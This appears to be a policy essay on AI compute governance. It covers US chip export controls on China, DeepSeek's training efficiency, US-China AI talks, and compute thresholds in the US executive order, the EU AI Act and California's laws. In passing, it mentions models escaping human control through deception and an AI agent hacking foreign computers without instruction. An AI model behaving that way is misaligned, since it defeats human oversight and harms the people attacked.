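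American policy then became stricter. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*. It also acted against data centres abroad that rented computing power to Chinese companies. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities had been investigating for more than two years over possible smuggling.

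Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any, and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed. The chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer", he said, according to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Smuggling is a problem for the proponents' idea of counting chips as they leave the factory, since a government also has to know where they go afterwards. Two bills that would tighten the controls have support from both parties, but policy could also loosen again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

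The argument has hardly changed since 2022. Huang still says restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Amodei has an interest too, because Chinese developers compete with his company.

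### Retaliation with minerals

China did retaliate in December 2024 by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to satellites. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip controls. China has an advantage in some minerals similar to the one the United States and its allies have in AI chips. In 2025 it produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony.

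China's later restrictions had more to do with tariffs. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), China put controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, and broadened the controls in October. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed to a truce later that month. Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* reports that the truce paused China's newest controls on rare earths and cut American tariffs, but left the dispute over Nvidia's chips unresolved.

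The chip controls therefore explain the December 2024 ban much better than they explain the whole conflict over minerals. China suspended that ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. A separate ban on supplying the US military remains in force, as do general licensing requirements. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated.

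China's suspended rare earth controls can still influence American decisions. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) lists the fear of losing rare earths among the arguments against stricter chip controls. But the threat has limits. When Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, China warned of countermeasures but extended the suspension a week later. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who thought bringing back the rare earth controls would wreck a truce that China also wanted.

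### How much did the controls cause?

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before October 2022. Earlier US restrictions on the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE had encouraged this. Shortly before the new controls, Bloomberg counted 19 Chinese companies among the world's 20 fastest-growing chip firms, up from eight a year earlier. Critics therefore can't attribute all of the later growth to the October 2022 rules.

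The controls probably helped Huawei most by bringing it customers. The Chinese government could pay Huawei to develop AI chips, but while Nvidia's were better and easy to buy, companies like Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to choose Huawei's. Once the United States restricted Nvidia's sales, these companies needed another supplier. Their orders gave Huawei revenue, and their engineers gained experience with its software. Beijing later pressured them too, so by 2026 it was no longer possible to separate the effects of the two governments' policies.

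The equipment controls worked in the opposite direction. SMIC's low yields and limited capacity are the main reason Huawei can't meet its orders, and Allen's strategy was meant to create such difficulties. But the October 2022 rules are not their only cause. ASML had never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, even before 2022, and making advanced chips in large numbers is hard for any newcomer.

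On this evidence, the critics were right that the controls would help Chinese chip companies win their home market, but so far wrong that China would quickly make up for what it could no longer buy. This is a partial loss for compute governance. Heim had said that the concentration of the supply chain could change, and in China it has begun to, with a growing number of AI chips now coming from factories that neither the United States nor its allies can count or control.

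The United States can decide separately whether to sell China chips and whether to sell it the machines to make them. Selling chips but not machines, roughly the American policy for most of 2026, could hold back Huawei most effectively, if Beijing allowed the imports. But every imported chip immediately gives Chinese AI developers more compute. Supporters of selling chips have to believe that a strong Chinese chip industry in several years is a bigger problem than more capable Chinese AI now.

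## Did the controls fail to hold back Chinese AI, as others predicted?

The more the controls were holding Chinese AI back, the more imported chips would help it. Some critics of the October 2022 rules expected the rules to barely slow China's progress. They thought Chinese developers would get by with older chips, new chips redesigned to fit the rules, computers rented abroad and chips obtained by evading the controls. The shortage might even lead developers to use compute more efficiently. Other critics worried more that the controls could worsen the rivalry between the United States and China and damage any cooperation on AI safety.

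Proponents thought it was too early to judge, since they expected the effect to grow every year.

### Chips redesigned to fit the rule

In the June 2023 interview, Wiblin asked why a Chinese developer couldn't train GPT-4 on older chips by running them for longer. Heim replied that he didn't think the controls prevented this yet, but said they would become "exponentially more effective over time". If the best chips double in speed every year, after four years a country limited to old chips needs 16 of them to match one new chip. Training runs also keep growing, so the country needs even more chips to keep up.

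For example, at the growth rates given earlier, the largest training runs grow about 85-fold over three years, while Nvidia's chips become nearly six times as powerful. To keep up, a developer who can buy the new chips needs roughly 15 times as many as before, while one who can buy only the old model needs about 85 times as many.

Heim didn't expect the rules, as they stood, to hold back Chinese AI. They covered a fast chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had responded by making versions of its A100 and H100 for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Heim estimated that the slower links would reduce a developer's training performance by 10 percent, or perhaps 30 percent. A developer could make up even a 30 percent loss with 43 percent more chips, and he thought anyone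 who considered AI important would pay for them. Nvidia could also keep selling China faster chips every year, as long as the links between them stayed slow. He wanted a rule that made training at least ten times harder.

The US government closed this gap on 17 October 2023. Both versions of the rule scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processed. The A100, for example, scores 312 × 16, or about 5,000. The first rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and had fast links to other chips. The revised rule dropped the condition about links and added a limit on performance per unit area of silicon, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips.

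| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations a second | Speed of links (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 990 trillion | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 990 trillion | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 900 | Not yet on sale | Allowed until April 2025 |

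The revision also restricted gaming hardware, a drawback that Heim had foreseen. Without the condition about links, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, was over the limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower one for China.

The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, had only 15 percent of the H100's computing speed. But it had fast links to other chips and more memory than the H100, which made it quite good at inference, or running finished models. The revised rule therefore restricted training much more than inference, which became more important once developers began to build reasoning models in late 2024.

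### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, the following month. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips. Many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed.

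V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By the six-operations rule, training it took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the computation estimated for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or a little under two months, and estimated its cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. It later put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000.

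People often compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the $100 million or more that Altman said GPT-4 cost, but his figure probably covered the model's whole development. At DeepSeek's price per operation, a run the size of GPT-4's would have cost about $34 million. DeepSeek said its figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. At the 2025 H100 price of $26,000 each, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost $53 million.

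V3 was very efficient, but it fit the existing trend of falling compute requirements. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, and a sixfold saving over that period means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The real rate was higher because V3 was better than the original GPT-4, but published estimates of the yearly factor range from 3 to 60. Dario Amodei, who supports the controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what anyone following the falling cost of AI should have expected.

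Scarcity clearly made DeepSeek more efficient in one respect. The H800's main weakness was its slow links, and DeepSeek worked hard to get around them. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication, and designed the model so that each token needed data from at most four servers. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this. The 20 units are 15 percent of the chip's total, which happens to fall within Heim's estimate of the penalty, though some of that communication work would have been necessary on an H100 too.

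But most of DeepSeek's efficiency gains came from methods that any developer would want, such as using a small part of the network at a time and training with 8-bit numbers. Whether or not the controls prompted this work, DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to far larger clusters. One company's work isn't enough to tell whether the controls sped up efficiency research overall.

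V3 and R1 are better evidence about the first version of the rule than about the controls in general. DeepSeek trained them on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The critics were therefore right about redesigned chips, and Heim had said much the same 18 months before V3 came out. Only later models, whose developers could no longer buy H800s, could test the revised rule.

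### Far fewer chips, a few months behind

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was not money but the ban on advanced chips. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. DeepSeek would have reason to complain about the controls if it wanted them lifted, but much less reason to point out a weakness in its own product.

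US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pointed to evidence that seems to contradict this. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best chip it could buy under licence. He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind" in doing so. Since Beijing had discouraged companies from buying H200s, the small number of orders reflects the government's priorities more than developers' needs.

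Estimates of computing power support the developers. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in its database of large AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. The database covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their clusters. It also counted machines by location, so a cluster that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese. But these problems alone cannot explain a ratio of five to one.

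The gap between the models is much smaller than that ratio might suggest. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Later in 2026, AISI and Epoch AI tested Chinese open-weight models for hacking ability and found them four to seven months behind.

A simple calculation shows how surprising this is. With r again standing for the yearly fall in the compute a capability needs, a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model after

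ln(5) / ln(r) years.

With r at 3, the lag would be about 18 months, and with r at 6, it would be about 11. A lag of seven months requires an r of about 16, which is within the published range, but other explanations for the short lag are at least as plausible. National totals are a poor guide to the size of single training runs, because American companies also use a lot of compute to serve customers. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, and some restricted chips have reached China illegally. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers, which chip controls do not prevent.

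The lag may also understate the gap between the two sides, as the results of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggested. If compute matters most for the hardest tasks and for running many copies of a model at once, a shortage would show up more clearly there than in a general test score.

### Why people read the same record differently

People who call the controls a failure usually judge them by the gap between the best American and Chinese models. By that measure, an American lead of several months after four years of controls falls well short of Jake Sullivan's aim, especially when anyone can download the Chinese models. People who call the controls a success compare Chinese AI with what it might have been without them. China has many good researchers, plenty of electricity and companies able to spend billions, so it might have caught up.

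The second view is hard to test, and its supporters can exploit this by crediting the controls if the gap is wide and claiming it would have been even narrower without them if it is narrow. Heim's forecast was more specific, because he expected the effect to grow. The lags measured in 2026 are at the short end of Epoch AI's range, which counts against his forecast.

No version of the controls stayed in force long enough for a fair test of whether they could hold back Chinese AI. For the first year, Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. The revised rule did limit China to much slower chips, such as the H20. If that limit had stayed the same and Nvidia's chips had kept improving at their past rate, the H20 would have had about a fortieth of the leading chip's speed by 2026. But in December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which calculates more than six times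 as fast as the H20.

Renting chips abroad also stayed possible for a long time. Egan and Heim described the problem in 2023, and the United States was still trying to deal with it three years later. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the licence requirement announced on 16 November 2026 exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. So the critics' forecast about foreign cloud services was good. The forecast that the controls would tighten failed partly because governments kept loosening them or left gaps, which proponents should have allowed for.

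Several kinds of evidence could help to decide between the two views:

- The training compute of leading Chinese models. If these models use far less compute than American ones of equal ability, better methods or copying explain the small gap. If they use about as much, the controls have leaked.
- The effect of the November 2026 rule. If rented chips were important, the gap should widen as Chinese developers lose access to them. If it doesn't, they either had other sources or didn't need the chips.
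- The results of the H200 sales that did go through. If the companies that received these chips soon catch up with the American leaders and similar companies without them don't, chips were the main constraint.
- The scale on which Chinese companies can run their models. A company that matches a rival's test scores but has to ration its service is short of compute in a way that the scores don't reveal.

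The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because American developers are adding chips at the same time. On the evidence so far, the controls seem to have left Chinese developers with much less compute without keeping them far behind in capability. That result is more disappointing for those who wanted to keep a capability out of China than for those who care about how many copies of a powerful model China can run.

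### Rivalry and cooperation

Heim had mixed feelings about the controls in 2023. On balance he favoured denying China both chips and the machines to make them, but he was more certain about the machines. He told Wiblin that he "would rather have some kind of treaties", but he thought the controls might calm the race. Whenever anyone proposed slowing AI down, he said, someone answered "But China", and that answer would be less convincing if China was clearly unable to lead. Everyone else could then slow down and look for an agreement.

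This hope has not come true. The small gap between American and Chinese AI that followed the controls revived the old argument for keeping the American lead. Bessent argued in November 2026 that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The critics' opposite forecast, that the controls would spoil cooperation, is harder to judge because the two governments did keep talking. China attended the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, two weeks after the October 2023 revision. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no joint statement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the two presidents agreed in November 2024 that the decision to use nuclear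 weapons must remain under human control.

The next formal step came under Trump. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

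In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he wanted the two sides to prevent misunderstandings and share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The incident channel may be the most useful part, but it needs a lot of preparation. In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. One likely case is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without being told to.

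The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi held their next summit, in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. His ministries objected to the rule, but he did not call off the talks. The two governments had scheduled another round for 27 November.

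Bessent said the presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes further than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the meeting. Washington also did not explain how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole.

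Chip controls and talks on AI can coexist, so the strong version of the critics' forecast was wrong. A weaker version, that rivalry would keep cooperation shallow, fits the record well. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations would allow. He said China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which made further agreement harder.

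The chip controls are only one source of this rivalry. Trump has rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI, which would limit an agreement even if Nvidia could sell freely to China. The controls hinder some agreements more than others. An incident channel would only require each side to pass on warnings, but a treaty limiting large training runs would probably need inspections like those Shavit proposed. China would then have to open its data centres to a country that is trying to keep chips out of them.

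## What did the first compute thresholds do about the doubts?

A treaty on training runs would need foreign inspectors, but a government can require companies to count and report their compute. The United States did this in October 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024. Both used compute to decide which developers had to give the authorities information or take precautions, and neither set a ceiling on training. The legal texts show which of the doubts their drafters had taken into account.

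### The US order

President Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required the Commerce Department to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception.

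That definition is about capability, which is hard to know before training. The order therefore gave Commerce provisional limits to use until it set its own:

- 10^26 operations for training any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data
- 10^20 operations a second for a computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal links

Developers of models above the thresholds had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

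The general limit was about five times the compute estimated for GPT-4. A cluster just large enough to report could complete a training run at that limit in about 39 days at 30 percent of its top speed. A cluster half that size could do it in 77 days, and its owner would not have had to report it, though the developer would still have had to report the model.

The biological threshold was a response to the doubt about narrow models, but it was probably too high to cover AlphaFold, the best-known example, which seems to have used only about an eighth as much compute.

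President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), he told officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order.

### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The July 2026 amendments kept this threshold, as the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows. They delayed other parts of the Act but not the duties for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

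A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the developer has to supply the evidence, such as test results showing that the model is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on the safeguards it has added, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

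The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but they describe how it intends to enforce the Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two rules dealt with the doubts as follows:

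| Doubt | US order of October 2023 | EU AI Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Commerce had to update the limits regularly | The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary |
| Fine-tuning | Covered models that were easy to make dangerous, but didn't say whether fine-tuning counted towards the limit | Counts the developer's own fine-tuning, but mostly exempts other people's |
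| Inference compute | Not counted | Counted if it produces private training data, but not when customers use the model |
| Several sites | Location didn't matter for models, but each cluster had to be in one data centre | Location doesn't matter |
| Small developers | Exempt below the limits | Lighter duties from about 10^23 FLOP, full duties above 10^25 |
| Confidentiality | No safeguards in the reporting section itself | Protection for trade secrets |

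### Which way should the numbers move?

Both rules allowed for a fixed threshold becoming outdated, but neither specified whether to raise or lower it. One rule's definition of danger implies raising the threshold, while the other's implies lowering it.

The US order covered particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, so Commerce would have had reason to lower the limit as algorithms improved. The order ended before anyone could learn how far Commerce would have lowered it.

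The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a level the European Commission says is not fixed. By that standard, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP looks low. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute, and a model trained with barely 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be among the most advanced now. The Commission could raise the threshold, but so far it has left developers to argue for exceptions one by one. Keeping it low is safer than missing a dangerous model, but it creates paperwork for companies well behind the leaders.

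Neither rule tried to keep older capabilities from spreading. The EU can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to compare that model with the most advanced ones. A model as dangerous as the most advanced models of 2024 might therefore not qualify in 2027.

### What counts as training?

The Act deals with gains after training more carefully than the US order did. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data before release as training compute. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the guidelines count the compute for all 100. This covers much of the cycle that worried Ord, in which a developer trains each new model on the last one's best answers.

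But the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the model that wrote the answers. Suppose a developer has a model like GPT-4 write a trillion tokens of private training data. This takes about 4.5 × 10^24 operations by Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the data takes another 4.8 × 10^22. The total is less than half the EU threshold, even though the small model learned from one whose training compute was above it. If the developer publishes the data, the compute used to generate it doesn't count either.

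These exceptions exist because nobody can reliably separate published AI-written text from everything else on the internet, and a developer may not know how much compute went into another company's model. But the exceptions leave one of the cheapest ways to catch up with a leading model out of the count.

Fine-tuning by outsiders is also mostly exempt. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, so nearly everyone falls below the threshold, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. The Commission wanted to spare small companies that adapt existing models. As a result, the compute threshold rarely applies to outsiders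 who make a model more dangerous.

Neither rule counts inference by customers. The EU partly makes up for this, because a model's autonomy and access to tools can determine whether the European Commission designates it. The Commission could therefore designate a modest model that becomes highly capable inside an agent program, if it finds out about the model.

### Many sites, small developers and secrets

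A developer can't avoid either model threshold by splitting a training run between data centres, because both are based on total operations, wherever they happen. The US limit for clusters was easier to avoid, because an owner could have kept two clusters in separate buildings, each just below 10^20 operations a second. The order's provisional rule for foreign cloud customers had the same weakness, since it covered only models trained on a single cluster above that limit.

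Under the EU guidelines, when a project has many participants, the coordinator is usually responsible, or sometimes the group as a whole. Covenant-72B, the large model trained over the internet, used a twentieth of the compute at which the full duties apply. But it passed 10^23 operations, above which the Commission normally counts a language model as general-purpose and subject to lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of its training data.

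The Commission had first proposed a lower figure for this second threshold, but raised it because its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academics and non-profit groups, which it didn't think the Act should cover. Developers who give their models away can also be exempt from some of the lighter duties, but not from the full ones. At the cloud prices that Sastry and colleagues assumed, 10^23 FLOP would cost about $500,000 and 10^25 about $50 million. The higher threshold therefore still excludes nearly all universities and small companies, though this will gradually change as compute gets cheaper.

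Confidentiality improved more on paper than in substance. The US reporting section required companies to describe how they protected their models but set no rules for how the government should protect the reports, although the Defense Production Act, on which it relied, has its own confidentiality clause. The EU promises to protect trade secrets in its files and in its public list of high-risk models. But developers must report their training compute to two significant figures, which is information that a rival would want.

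### California's veto and its second attempt

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Pistillo and colleagues note that the bill treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new model.

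The cost condition would have kept the bill limited to frontier models as compute got cheaper. A run of 10^26 operations cost about $500 million at the cloud prices used above. If price-performance doubled every two years, the cost would fall below $100 million in just under five years, and the bill would no longer cover a run of that size. This would protect small developers, but it would also leave the same capability unregulated once more people could afford it.

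Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it should have taken into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

This old doubt about narrow models was a fair criticism of any rule that relied on size alone. It was a weaker reason to leave large models unregulated, because a state that regulates large models can still add a rule for small ones.

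A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. All developers above the threshold have some duties, but the fullest, including publishing their plans for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Newsom probably signed the law because it requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. It doesn't answer the objection about small models, since it leaves them out too.

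New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also combine compute with a developer's revenue or size. This eases one of the doubts about competition, because a start-up that raises enough money to train a frontier model can cross the compute threshold before it has to meet every duty of an established company. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger, since a company with few customers may still have a model worth stealing or use a powerful one internally.

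### A filter, the company or the capability

Pistillo and colleagues make the best case for keeping compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, an auditor can check it afterwards, and it picks out expensive models without burdening everyone else. No other measure does all of this so easily. Test results come later than a compute estimate, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

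Compute is a much less reliable measure of what a particular model can do. Pistillo and colleagues cite early versions of GPT-3, whose arithmetic ability was close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then rose sharply. A regulator who knew only the compute could not have predicted which ability would appear at that point. This uncertainty matters less if crossing the threshold leads to tests than if it leads directly to a ban.

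There is also a good argument for regulating the company instead of each model. A leading developer moves compute between training, research, synthetic data and inference, and the same security team usually protects all its models. The EU guidelines don't count compute used for exploratory research, even when that research leads to much better training methods. They apply to models on the market, including some that a company uses internally to provide a service, but they less clearly cover a model used only for research inside the company. Rules for the whole company could cover all of this without requiring regulators to decide which operations belong to which model. However, they would miss a newcomer that is too small to qualify but has found a method that needs less compute.

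The United States has since tried a third approach. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold. It told officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement.

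Testing for a dangerous ability avoids most of the problems with counting compute. Whether the ability came from a large training run, a better algorithm or a clever agent program doesn't matter, as long as the testers use the same methods an attacker would. But the order covers only hacking, outsiders can't check classified tests, and developers may not offer their models for testing. A compute threshold could help with the last problem if every developer above it had to take part, with further duties based on the results.

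The EU's system already works somewhat like this, since it starts with the amount of compute used in training and then considers evidence about capability. It is better at exempting harmless models above the threshold than at finding dangerous ones below it, because developers above the threshold have a strong reason to show that their models are harmless, while those below it have little reason to tell the Commission that a small model is dangerous.
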